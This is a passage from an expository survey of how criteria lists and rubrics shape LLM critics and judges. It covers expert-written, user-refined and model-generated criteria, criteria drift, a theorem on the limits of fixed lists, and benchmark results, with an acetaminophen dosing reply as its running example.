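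CodeLlama's total of 1,904 on programs, well above GPT-4's 1,494, looks odd for the same reason. CodeLlama probably complained more readily and the grader accepted most of its complaints, since it seems unlikely that a small open model was the better code reviewer.

Claude 2 had altered half of the texts to break particular criteria, so the researchers could in principle have checked whether critics found those faults without also faulting the texts on other criteria. Those figures would have helped here, but the researchers don't report them, perhaps because nobody had confirmed that Claude 2 made the changes correctly.

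Later critics can avoid part of this problem by reporting passes as well as failures, which lets them cover the entire list without inventing complaints. The prompt in *IF-CRITIC* (2025) gives the critic a whole checklist of constraints from a user's instructions. For each constraint, the critic must write an explanation that refers to details of the answer, then state whether the answer follows the constraint.

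### Did the comments get worse?

More criticism could still be worth having if each comment stayed as good. Dividing the helpful criticisms by all criticisms gives a mixed picture:

| Critic and task | Helpful share without criteria | Helpful share with criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, introductions | 90% | 96% |
| GPT-4, posts | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-4, programs | 94% | 95% |
| Claude 2, programs | 91% | 96% |
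| Command, introductions | 93% | 89% |
| WizardCoder, programs | 93% | 89% |
| LongAlpaca, posts | 65% | 56% |

The share rose for GPT-4 on all three tasks and for Claude 2 on programs, although Claude 2 was grading its own comments. It fell in the other eight combinations of model and task, usually by less than five points.

Most of these changes are too small to rely on, because a shift of two or three points could easily come from the grader's mistakes. Two researchers labelled a sample of criticisms by hand and called 82% of them helpful. A grader that always answered "helpful" would therefore have been right about 82% of the time, and Claude 2 was right 88.5% of the time.

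With the full list of criteria, LongAlpaca's helpful criticisms of Reddit posts rose from 165 to 557, but its unhelpful ones rose from 87 to 446. The helpful share fell from about 65% to 56%, which is enough to matter. Someone who posted a story idea would have received more than four unhelpful comments instead of about one, along with five or six helpful ones. A longer list can therefore make a weak critic's feedback both more thorough and more tiresome. By contrast, GPT-4's unhelpful comments on introductions fell from 57 to 42, while its helpful ones nearly doubled.

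### When the score does not come from the list

LLMCrit also gave one group of critics the standards it would use to mark all of them, so the result was bound to favour that group to some extent. A critic gets no credit for finding a serious fault that the list doesn't mention, as with the phrase "completely safe" in the acetaminophen reply.

Studies that rate feedback on its general quality avoid this, and they find smaller effects. Lan and colleagues trained a small critic to write a description of the task, a set of criteria and a reference answer before it criticized anything, and they removed each of these from the training data in turn. Removing the criteria lowered GPT-4's rating of the critiques the least, from 5.71 to 5.46 out of 10. Removing the reference answer lowered it to 5.21, and removing the task description lowered it to 5.12. An expert's list might help more than this comparison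 suggests, because this critic wrote the criteria itself and may have learned little from them. Revisions based on the critiques got slightly better without the criteria, which Lan and colleagues could not explain.

*FeedEval* compared three prompts for feedback on essays: one with the scoring rubric, one with the scores that human graders had given the essay, and one with both. The rubric alone produced the most helpful feedback for 50% of essays, compared with 41% for both together and 9% for the scores alone. But it produced the most valid feedback for only 9% of essays, compared with 64% for both together. One possible reason is that a critic with only the rubric has to guess how well the essay meets it, so it may criticize the wrong things. Every prompt included the rubric, the scores, or both, so the comparison can't show how much a rubric helps compared with no guidance.

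People may not find rubric-based feedback much more helpful either. In *iRULER* (2026), writers gave it an average helpfulness rating of 1.7, compared with 1.5 for ordinary written feedback. But a version designed to make the rubric easier to understand reached 2.3.

Which kind of evidence matters more depends on the purpose of the critique. A company whose programmers must follow Google's style guide wants a critic that covers the guide, so a score based on it is the right measure. A novelist who wants to know why a chapter drags has no such list, and so has less reason to be impressed by LLMCrit's totals.

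### Do stronger critics still miss standards they were not given?

GPT-4 and Claude 2 are several generations old, and a newer critic might know what good work requires and so need a list less. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its 30 tasks put a model in a specialist role with its own rules, such as reviewing a podcast for ethical problems under 18 requirements. Each model had up to five attempts. The researchers measured how many of the requirements failed by the first attempt were met by the best later one.

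| What the model received before trying again | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its earlier answer | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the news that they failed | 34.4% |
| A critique from a critic without the grading rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique from a critic with the grading rubric | 73.8% |

A critique written without the rubric helped no more than a fresh attempt. Opus 4.7 did worse with the critique, repairing 26% of the failures compared with 37% when it started again. When the critic had the rubric, the repair rate doubled.

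The critics differed in style as well as in access to the rubric. For Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, the critic with the rubric gave direct instructions, which are presumably easier to follow, while the critic without it asked probing questions. But this difference can't account for most of the result, because the gap remained large for the other three models, which got questions in both conditions: 44% against 75% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 42% against 70% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 31% against 72% for Qwen3.6 Max.

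Some requirements are very hard to guess, so even a careful critic can miss them without the rubric. One task casts the model as a strength coach for women aged 18 to 70, and a 20-year-old who plays on a men's netball team asks for a chest workout. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly refused, but the rubric also required it to give the user's gender as the reason, and it kept citing the netball team instead. Its critic had the rubric and asked questions about this, yet all five attempts failed. A critic without the rubric would have had little reason to raise the point.

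In programming, a strong model can identify most of the criteria for success without a list. When Yen and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 only that its code had failed, it solved 81% of one set of problems within five attempts, compared with 64% when it made five independent attempts. On a harder set, it solved 62%, compared with 36%. On the specialist tasks, the same message raised success by only about one point on average across six models. Weaker models gained little from it even in programming. So a list of criteria seems to matter most where the standards are local or unusual, or where the critic isn't strong enough to work them out.

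Models also miss standards when they review their own work. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, with about ten yes-or-no criteria for each. An answer passes only if it meets all of them. When models could revise their answers over five turns with no guidance, no model's pass rate rose by more than 2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's went from 29.5% to 31.3%. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became about 70% shorter after the first turn, and the model mostly confirmed its earlier answer.

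Lee and colleagues then gave two models the complete checklist, without saying which items their answers had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose to 70.7% after one revision and 75.8% by the last turn. Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, rose from 4.7% to 48.2%. Both models could fix many of their faults once they had the checklist, so finding the faults had been harder than fixing them.

The increase probably overstates the value of knowing the standards. Most of the problems came with a reference answer but no checklist, so models wrote the criteria from that answer and the researchers corrected them. Such criteria can reveal part of the solution, especially in mathematics, which made up about a third of the problems. Llama may have passed more often partly because the checklist contained parts of the right answer.

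Lee and colleagues also gave the models feedback on only half of the criteria. The models handled that half well but still struggled with the rest. They evidently didn't infer the missing criteria from the ones they saw, so a critic with a good but incomplete list is likely to miss whatever the list's author forgot.

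## How do people draw up a list, and can it be complete?

How people make a list partly determines what it leaves out. Experts may write criteria for a question before anyone has answered it. Users may start with a rough list and change it as they grade. Criteria may also come from reviewers' existing comments or from published guidelines, which are the source of LLMCrit's lists.

### Experts write criteria for each question

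*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the physicians who wrote criteria for each HealthBench conversation came from 60 countries. This range probably helps with questions like the acetaminophen one, because brand names and tablet strengths vary between countries. For that question, a physician might write a criterion such as "States a maximum for 24 hours."

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process for research reports. One person drafts a question and its criteria. A second reviews them and works with the first until both are satisfied. A third then reviews the result independently and makes the final changes. None of them use a language model, because people who start from a model's draft may stay too close to it. For a request to explain a medical treatment, one sample criterion is that the answer mentions side effects or costs,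 even though the user didn't ask about them.

This process produced 2,593 criteria for 101 questions. Building the whole benchmark, including the criteria, took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per question and just over an hour per criterion. The "experts" had strong backgrounds in science or technology and chose subjects they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists in them.

HealthBench has the most criteria of any set in Chen and colleagues' overview. Among the newer sets there, BigFinanceBench has 15,656 criteria for 928 financial research tasks. The number per task varies much more than these totals suggest:

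| Set | Type of work | Criteria per task |
|---|---|---|
| *APEX-Agents* (2026) | Banking, consulting and legal tasks | 4 on average |
| HealthBench | Health conversations | About 10 on average |
| BigFinanceBench | Financial research | About 17 on average |
| *LifeSearch* (2026) | Research for everyday life and work | 20 on average |
| Sharma and colleagues | Research reports | 26 on average |
| *FinProBench* (2026) | Financial analysis | 43 (median) |

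Part of the difference comes from what the experts chose to include. For *APEX-Agents*, the experts listed only what an answer needs to count as complete, which for some banking tasks is a single figure. For *LifeSearch*, the experts also listed things that would be nice to have and things the user only implied.

Several teams have tried to reduce the work. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a model drafts criteria from the question and an expert's reference answer. An expert then rewrites and weights them, and at least one other expert reviews the result. In *FinProBench*, each task inherits 60–70% of its criteria from a list for the relevant professional role, which cuts the work from about four hours per task to 35 minutes. However, a gap in the role's list carries over to every task that uses it, unless someone notices.

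Large sets of criteria also need a lot of correction. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, 71 experts reviewed 32,274 criteria and recommended 3,842 changes, or about one for every eight criteria. The developers later adapted the tasks and selected among the criteria without another human review, so the experts didn't approve the final lists in full.

### Users refine criteria while they grade

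A developer who uses a language model in a product often has plenty of outputs to look at but no criteria for judging them. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool called EvalGen for this situation. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests yes-or-no criteria.
2. The developer edits or deletes these and adds others.
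3. GPT-4 writes several tests for each criterion, as short programs or as prompts for a judge.
4. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad.
5. EvalGen keeps the test for each criterion that best matches the developer's marks.

The developer can also grade a few outputs before choosing any criteria.

Nine practitioners tried EvalGen on a prompt that extracts up to three well-known names from a tweet. They had up to 40 minutes. They usually deleted some of the suggested criteria and added one or two of their own. One criterion was that everything extracted should be a proper noun.

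The researchers also compared EvalGen with SPADE, a tool that chooses criteria without asking anyone. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four tests caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Each set wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On a medical task, EvalGen did no better than SPADE but needed three tests instead of five. Members of the research team picked EvalGen's criteria and also decided which outputs were bad, so an ordinary user might gain less from it.

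The rubric editor in *iRULER* is for people who want feedback on writing. The user describes the task, names the criteria, gives each a weight and describes three to six levels of performance, with optional suggestions from a model. A model then scores the rubric itself on whether the criteria fit the task, whether the levels are distinct, and whether the language is descriptive. It can explain each score and propose a better rubric. The user then tries the rubric on a text and returns to the editor to fix whatever went wrong.

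In an experiment with 36 people, rubrics made with this editor averaged 86 out of 100, compared with 80 for those made with scores but no explanations and 78 for those made with only general comments. The scoring model used the same three questions the editor had coached people on. The gap was similar when a model scored the rubrics without those questions, but no human experts rated them.

Six other people went through the whole cycle and revised their rubrics about twice on average. One noticed that the criterion "Organization" was also producing corrections to grammar, and decided to narrow it to structure. Another found it tiring to judge the rubric and the essay at once, and said it "felt like my brain was splitting in two".

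### Comments and spoken reasoning become criteria

Experts often state their standards in reviews and discussions without making a list. *SLR-Eval* (2026) draws on discussions of proposed changes to software. Three language models read each proposal and the experts' discussion of it, and extracted yes-or-no criteria. After some automated revision, researchers checked each criterion twice against the discussion. They revised 195 of the 1,709 criteria, split 96, merged 46 and dropped 75. The researchers didn't have to write criteria from scratch, but they still made more than 3,400 checks.

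*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) provides software for turning feedback into a shared checklist. The software uses a model to convert comments into questions, merge those that mean the same thing and remove those that are too general or too specific. It also tests whether a model can apply each question, then selects a final set. Suppose one reader of the acetaminophen reply asks "How long is a few days?" and another says "I still don't know when to call a doctor." Both comments could become the single criterion "Gives a number of days after which to see a doctor."

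People can use spoken reasoning in much the same way. People, models or both talk through their evaluation of a text, and a model groups their remarks and turns each group into questions. For example, a pharmacist's remark "Two tablets of what strength?" could become the criterion "Gives the dose in milligrams."

The evidence that these lists are better is limited. On 100 news summaries, a list made from spoken reasoning matched expert ratings better than a list made from definitions of the dimensions, on three of the four dimensions. Zhou and Tan scored 100 author replies to peer reviews. Scores from a list made from feedback had a rank correlation of 0.19 with the reviewers' ratings, compared with 0.27 for a list made from set dimensions, but that difference is too small to mean much with 100 replies. A list made from comments also omits any fault that no reviewer mentioned.

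### Editing a bad criterion

First drafts usually need editing, whoever writes them. Suppose someone proposes this criterion for the acetaminophen reply: "Gives safe and complete dosing advice with appropriate warnings." The usual rules would change it step by step:

| Rule | Problem | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Make one point | A reply could give a good dose but no warnings | "Gives a safe dose" (the rest moves to other criteria) |
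| Make it checkable | People may disagree about what is safe | "States a maximum for 24 hours" |
| Make it self-contained | The judge has to know the right maximum, and a reply that allows 100 tablets would pass | "States a maximum of 4,000 mg or less for 24 hours" |
| Allow other good answers | "Eight 500 mg tablets" is just as good | "States a maximum of 4,000 mg or less for 24 hours, in milligrams or in tablets of a stated strength" |

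The figure of 4,000 mg is a common limit for adults, and a physician might choose a lower one for this person.

*FinProBench* aims for criteria worded so that two evaluators give the same score at least 90% of the time. Its developers also try to write criteria that an answer can't satisfy without real competence. In *APEX-Agents*, experts test each list by grading an ideal answer against it. If an ideal acetaminophen reply only told the person not to exceed the limit on the package, it would fail the revised criterion, and the experts would have to decide whether to change the criterion or the answer.

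Short examples can help too. When Sharma and colleagues added a few to each criterion, agreement between judges and humans rose by one to three points on yes-or-no verdicts. Agreement fell by about 20 points when a model expanded the wording instead.

Duplicate criteria count the same strength or fault twice. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, derive an upper bound on how often a judge picks the wrong answer. Suppose there are m equally weighted criteria, each better than chance by a margin μ, with noise of variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between the noise in any two. The bound is then exp(−Ξ/2), where Ξ = mμ²/(σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)). Ten independent criteria make Ξ ten times as large as one criterion does, but only 1.8 times as large if ρ is 0.5. This result applies to verdicts; in written feedback, a duplicate mostly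 makes the critic repeat itself.

The last step is to add weights and negative criteria. Sharma and colleagues use weights from −5 to +5, reserving +4 and +5 for essential requirements and −4 and −5 for severe errors. The negative criterion "Says that acetaminophen is completely safe", worth −5, would catch the phrase that the earlier list of twelve criteria missed.

Suppose the revised criterion for the daily maximum replaces the old one and is worth 5 points, and the other eleven criteria are worth 2 each. The original reply passes three of those eleven, so it scores 6/27, or 0.22. With the negative criterion, it scores (6 − 5)/27, or 0.04.

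### Criteria drift

The people who tested EvalGen kept changing their standards as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They say people need criteria to grade outputs, but also find out what their criteria are by grading. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had.

For example, two participants at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the extracted items be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes turned the hashtag #Nike into "Nike", and wasn't sure whether to allow it. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this person said.

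Participants also sometimes agreed on the wording of a criterion but meant different things by it. All nine wanted no hashtags in the output. One meant that the model shouldn't extract Nike from a hashtag at all, while another wanted Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same test, which checked for the # character and so suited only the second person.

Some of this drift is useful, because people learn something about what they want when they see a new fault. The change from "all" to "most" is harder to interpret. The participants may have realized that their first rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to suit what the model could do. Lowering standards in this way may be acceptable for a developer with one product, but it would be a problem in a comparison of several models, because the criteria would favour the model whose outputs people saw first.

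Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria may never settle completely, because new outputs keep raising new questions. They compare this to courts refining standards as new cases arrive. Their study was too short to test the idea and didn't measure how much each list changed. It involved only nine experienced developers, and only three restarted the process to revise their criteria. Still, teachers also revise rubrics as they see more students' mistakes, so the pattern isn't unique to this tool.

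One practical response is to grade some outputs before finalizing the list. A participant who hadn't done so thought everyone should look at 20 outputs first. Anyone who changes a criterion later should regrade the earlier outputs. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people who build judges record what their criteria miss, whether they changed the criteria after testing the judge, and why they stopped revising.

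### The case against any fixed list

D. Royce Sadler, an Australian researcher on educational assessment, raised a similar problem in a 1989 paper. He distinguished the criteria that a marker consciously applies from latent ones, which come to mind only when something in the work prompts them. For example, few people would think to write the criterion "does not call the drug completely safe" before they had read a reply that made this claim.

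In *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009), Sadler argued that criteria chosen in advance can't fully capture a marker's judgement. Any list leaves out many possible criteria, the ones it includes overlap, and markers interpret them differently. An essay can do well on each criterion and still be mediocre as a whole, or be excellent despite a modest total score.

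That argument is strongest if the overall judgement is right when it conflicts with the total. But the judgement may be wrong because the marker likes the prose, and preventing that sort of influence is one reason for having a list. Even so, a conflict gives the marker a reason to check whether the list has missed something.

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, give a mathematical argument. Suppose that each criterion cᵢ assigns a number to every answer, and that R is the answer's true quality. A judge with a fixed list of n criteria estimates quality with a weighted sum:

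R̂ = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + αₙcₙ + β

They prove that for any finite list, some measure of quality R varies between answers but has zero correlation with every such sum. A judge using the list to predict R can then do no better than guess the average of R every time, which gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of R.

In the proof, each criterion, minus its average, is a vector, and covariance is the inner product. The n criteria span at most n dimensions. If the space of possible quality measures has more than n dimensions, at least one direction is at right angles to all the criteria, and a quality measure that points in that direction is uncorrelated with every criterion.

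A small example makes this easier to see. Suppose a company sends four kinds of letter equally often. The greeting can be formal or casual, and so can the closing. The list has two criteria, "the greeting is formal" and "the closing is formal", but readers care only whether the two match:

| Greeting | Closing | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Formal | 1 |
| Formal | Casual | 0 |
| Casual | Formal | 0 |
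| Casual | Casual | 1 |

Half of the letters with a formal greeting are good, and so are half of those with a casual one. The same is true of the closings. The covariance between each criterion and quality is therefore 1/4 − (1/2 × 1/2) = 0, so no choice of weights helps predict quality. The best weighted estimate is 0.5 for every letter, with a mean squared error of 0.25.

The theorem covers only weighted sums. In the example, a judge that used the rule "good if both answers are the same" could predict quality perfectly from the same two criteria. The theorem also requires enough different cases. With N equally likely cases, the possible quality measures span N − 1 dimensions once their averages are removed, so the theorem is guaranteed to hold only if N − 1 is greater than n, the number of criteria. Adding the criterion "the greeting and closing match" to the example gives three criteria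 for four letters, and a weighted sum can then reproduce any measure of quality.

Real tasks have far more possible answers than criteria, so the theorem usually applies. But it shows only that the list misses some measure of quality, which may not be one anybody cares about. In a bounded task, people know a good deal about what quality depends on. For example, the safety of dosing advice almost certainly depends in part on whether it states a correct maximum dose. If the task is to follow a particular style guide, a list that covers the whole guide is complete by definition.

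Chen and colleagues go beyond the theorem when they write that, as tasks become more varied, the chance that a fixed list still matches true quality approaches zero. The proof contains no such probability, and Gupta and colleagues say that their results illustrate possible failures and don't refute fixed lists in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover written criticism, so a critic could still give useful advice on the greeting and the closing even if the total score predicted nothing.

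### Revised lists and lists for each task

Lists don't have to stay fixed. People can revise them, as EvalGen's users did, or write new ones for each question, as HealthBench's physicians did. Gupta and colleagues favour having a model generate criteria for each question. They conjecture informally that this could in principle avoid the problem, but they don't prove it.

A new list is also finite, so the same theorem can apply to answers to that one question. Changing the list helps only if the change reflects something that makes these answers good. In the letter example, someone has to notice that readers dislike a mismatch. People often learn such things by looking at actual work, which is a good reason to treat criteria drift as information and not just as inconsistency.

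Both remedies take time. Writing a separate list for each question can take many hours, and Shen and colleagues observe that expert lists are often precise but can still have limited coverage. Revising a list makes scores from before and after the change harder to compare. If a company adds a penalty for saying "completely safe" in March, it has to regrade February's replies before it can tell whether its chatbot has improved.

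## Can language models write the criteria themselves?

In Sharma and colleagues' work, experts spent about 28 hours on the question and criteria for each research task. A language model can write a list of criteria in seconds, and it usually looks sensible, but in Dhole's tests on health questions such lists missed more than half of the physicians' criteria. Some judges also do worse with a model-written list than with no list. The lists tend to improve when the model is given more than the instruction, such as expert criteria for similar questions or several good answers to the same question.

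### From an instruction to a list

Zhou and Tan's AutoChecklist software offers five ways to generate a checklist. Three produce one list for a whole collection of work, starting from feedback, spoken reasoning or definitions of dimensions. The other two, direct and contrastive generation, produce a new list for each request.

Direct generation takes a single prompt. In TICK (Cook et al., 2024), a model turns an instruction into two to eight yes-or-no questions. A judge answers the questions for each response, and the response's score is the share of yes answers.

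Suppose a user wants an email that sells website speed optimization to owners of online shops. The email should be as short as possible and focus on the money the service would make them. A direct prompt might produce these questions (invented here):

- Does the email offer website speed optimization?
- Does the email address owners of online shops?
- Is the email as short as possible?
- Does the email focus on revenue?

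The questions mostly repeat the request. The third is also hard to answer, because almost any email could be shorter.

RubricRAG, the method in Dhole's paper, shows the model lists of criteria written by experts. It searches a collection of questions that already have expert lists and finds the ones closest in meaning to the new question. It puts these questions and their lists into the prompt, 20 for health questions and 5 for research questions, and the model then writes a list for the new question. This works only in a field where experts have already written many lists.

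Contrastive generation derives criteria by comparing answers of different quality. *OpenRubrics* (2025) compares a preferred answer with a rejected one and keeps only the criteria consistent with the recorded preference. If there are no recorded preferences, a model can produce the answers as well as the criteria. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes the criteria, generates and edits answers, and compares them in pairs, for up to ten rounds.

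Contrastive methods don't always beat a simple prompt like TICK. Zhou and Tan compared one with TICK on 100 pairs of answers, with GPT-5 mini writing the lists and GPT-5 applying them. The preferred answer scored higher in 75 pairs with TICK and in 70 with the contrastive method, a difference that could be chance in a sample of this size. They didn't test GPT-5 without a list, so we can't tell whether either method helped.

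### Splitting criteria that too many answers meet

Shen and colleagues' method, recursive rubric decomposition (RRD), starts from the idea that different answers must differ in some respect. If most of them meet a criterion, it is too broad to separate them. The procedure is:

1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four answers to the instruction.
2. A model reads the instruction and the eight answers, and proposes criteria.
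3. If more than two answers meet a criterion, the model proposes two narrower ones.
4. Filters remove criteria that favour an answer from a weak model (Llama 3 8B) over one from GPT-4o, contradict another criterion, or largely repeat one.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
6. The method sets the weights.

The preferred weighting reduces double counting. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores, the weights are proportional to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where **1** is a column of ones. Suppose the scores on three criteria each have a variance of 1, the first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent of both. The first two criteria then each get a weight of 1/√1.8, or about 0.75, and the third gets 1.

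This calculation needs no human labels, but it assumes that the criteria are about equally informative once their correlations are removed. That assumption may be reasonable for an essay, but it would suit the acetaminophen reply less well, because stating a dangerous maximum daily dose matters more than leaving out any number of courtesies.

Shen and colleagues show what RRD did with the request for a sales email. The first list had seven criteria:

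- The email offers website speed optimization.
- It addresses owners of online shops.
- It names a concrete benefit in money or revenue.
- It has no more than 100 words.
- It avoids jargon and irrelevant technical detail.
- It includes a call to action.
- It avoids generic claims.

The final list had 30 criteria. Some of the additions are useful, such as one calling for a subject line that mentions both website speed and sales. Others call for a case study, industry statistics, a metaphor or story, the benefits for mobile users and the steps of the optimization process. One calls for details of techniques such as caching, although the first list discouraged technical detail.

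The 100-word limit disappeared, leaving only a vague criterion about concise language. An email that met all 30 criteria would be long, but the user had asked for the shortest one possible, so a critic using this list would probably give bad advice. The filter that compares a weak model with a strong one may be part of the cause. Shen and colleagues warn that it can fail where people prefer brevity, and it would have removed the word limit if the weak model had kept to it and the strong one had not.

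The RRD paper also says that its lists adapt in length to the difficulty of the task. For a trick question about how many apples are left, RRD ended with only eight criteria, though the two it added both reward imaginative storytelling. Across larger sets of tasks, the length adapts less than this example suggests. In *Rubricon* (2026), the average length of the experts' lists ranged from 7 criteria in one set of tasks to 31 in another, while RRD's averages stayed between 23 and 27.

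### Naming the faults in a list

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) presents RIFT, a classification of the ways that criteria lists fail. Three experts wrote free-form critiques of real rubrics, and GPT-5.2 proposed failure types from these critiques. The experts then applied the types to more rubrics, revising the types until further rubrics revealed nothing new. One version of RIFT has nine types, while Chen and colleagues describe eight. They report that automated checks for these failures reached an F1 of up to 0.86 against expert labels.

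Many of the failures appear in RRD's list for the sales email. The definitions in this table follow *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies RIFT to medical benchmarks:

| Failure | Definition | Example from the email list |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Relies on matters of taste without an objective anchor | A metaphor or story that creates a "vivid image" |
| Non-atomic | Combines several requirements | Emotional appeal, urgency and interest in the service |
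| Ungrounded | Calls for a factual check but gives no means of making it | A reference to a well-known company or study, which could be invented |
| Missing | Leaves out a checkable requirement | A limit on the number of words |
| Redundant | Covers the same thing twice | Two criteria on search-engine rankings |
| Hackable | Allows a high score without better work | Extra statistics and case studies earn points even if they spoil the email |

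RIFT also includes low signal, a failure in which a list gives nearly the same score to answers of clearly different quality. People often can't detect this just by reading the list, so they have to try it on real answers.

### How close are generated lists to expert ones?

Dhole compares a generated list with an expert one using three measures. Suppose the expert list has m criteria c₁, …, cₘ and the generated list has n criteria g₁, …, gₙ. The function s gives the similarity of two criteria from 0 to 1, τ is a threshold, and **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then:

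Missed = (1/m) Σᵢ **1**[maxⱼ s(cᵢ, gⱼ) < τ]

Unmatched = (1/n) Σⱼ **1**[maxᵢ s(gⱼ, cᵢ) < τ]

Redundant = (2/(n(n − 1))) Σⱼ<ₖ **1**[s(gⱼ, gₖ) > τ]

These are the share of expert criteria that resemble no generated criterion, the share of generated criteria that resemble no expert criterion, and the share of pairs of generated criteria that are too similar to each other.

For example, suppose an expert writes four criteria for the acetaminophen reply, and a model writes five:

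| Generated criterion | Closest expert criterion |
|---|---|
| Gives the dose in milligrams | Gives the dose in milligrams |
| States a daily limit | States a maximum for 24 hours |
| Says how much is too much in one day | States a maximum for 24 hours |
| Does not call the drug completely safe | None |
| Has a friendly tone | None |

The expert's other two criteria, on body weight and cold remedies, have no match, so the missed rate is 2/4, or 0.50. The unmatched rate is 2/5, or 0.40. The two criteria about a daily limit form one redundant pair out of ten, a rate of 0.10.

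Unmatched criteria can be valid, although Dhole calls them "hallucinations". In this example, the expert forgot the criterion about "completely safe", which would catch the worst phrase in the reply. The criterion about a friendly tone is also unmatched, but it hardly matters. The measure treats both the same, so someone has to read the unmatched criteria before deciding whether they are mistakes.

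Dhole tested Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on HealthBench questions. With a similarity threshold of 0.2, the results were:

| What the model saw | Missed | Unmatched | Redundant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 56% | 56% | 13% |
| The question and retrieved expert lists | 41% | 42% | 17% |

These rates depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.1, only 9% of the criteria written from the question alone were unmatched. The comparison between the methods is therefore more informative than the exact figures. Retrieval reduced both the missed and unmatched rates but increased repetition.

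Training the model on physicians' lists was less successful. The trained model's criteria were closer in wording to the physicians' than those from the plain prompt, but a model that compared the criteria by meaning rated them less similar.

One question in this test came from a person in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. The physicians' list included advice to raise the hips if the umbilical cord slips out first, and a penalty for suggesting manoeuvres that a person in labour can't perform on themselves. From the question alone, Qwen wrote general criteria about warning signs and urgent transfer. With retrieved lists, it added practical preparations for transport but still didn't mention the cord.

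Five of the ten criteria in Qwen's first list also had the wrong sign. For example, an answer lost five points if it "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", which is good behaviour. An answer that met all ten criteria would earn 17 points and lose 17, for a score of zero.

If such errors are common, they may help explain another of Dhole's results. Physician-written answers averaged 0.37 under the physicians' own criteria, but −0.04 under lists that Qwen wrote from the question alone. With retrieval, the average was 0.37 or 0.41, depending on whether Qwen reasoned before writing the list. A person reading the first list would probably notice the wrong signs quickly, but an automated scoring system just adds up the points.

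*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. It compares 116 human-written checklist items with 158 that GPT-4o generated for InFoBench, a set of detailed instructions. By the paper's count, 67 of the human items (58%) had an equivalent among the generated ones, and 104 of the generated items (66%) had an equivalent among the human ones. For instance, both lists checked whether a recommendation letter had about 250 words.

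In Dhole's terms, this is a missed rate of 42% and an unmatched rate of 34%. The results described as "over half overlap" and "poorly aligned" are therefore closer than those phrases suggest. The remaining difference could come from the stronger model, from people matching items by meaning, or from the tasks. The tasks differ in whether the request contains the criteria, as it does with a word limit but not with the right response to a slipped umbilical cord.

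Furuhashi and colleagues found that items unique to the human lists tended to check the format of the output, while items unique to the generated lists often covered important points that the request left unstated. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared three kinds of list for research questions head to head. Lists from its own automated method won 70% of their comparisons, lists from a plain model won 40%, and human-written lists won 28%. An expert list is still a useful reference, but a generated list that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong.

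### When generated criteria make verdicts worse

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Shen and colleagues. They tested judges on part of JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, using the 350 pairs in which GPT-4o wrote both answers. They also used PPE, a set of about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers. Each judge also wrote the criteria it used. These are the percentages of correct choices:

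| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the instruction alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Criteria written from the instruction alone lowered the judge's accuracy by at least 10 points in every column. Adding sample answers recovered most of that loss, but the judge was still slightly less accurate than with no criteria in three of the four columns. Only RRD raised accuracy above the no-criteria baseline in all four columns.

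An accuracy of 42.9% is worse than guessing, and ties may explain part of it. The judge picks an answer only if its total is higher, so it picks neither when both meet the same criteria. If Shen and colleagues counted ties as errors, a vague list could bring accuracy below 50% even if the judge never picked the worse answer.

The prompts may also have hurt the judge on JudgeBench. The prompt for writing criteria forbids any criterion that answers the question directly, and the prompt for applying them forbids outside knowledge. On a mathematics problem, the judge could check whether an answer explains its steps but might have no basis for checking the result. In one legal question, the model had to choose one of ten options and write that option's letter five times. RRD's first and final lists cover the relevant legal concepts, but neither includes a criterion that gives the right option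 or requires the letter to be repeated. The prompts can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell on PPE, where the labels are people's preferences.

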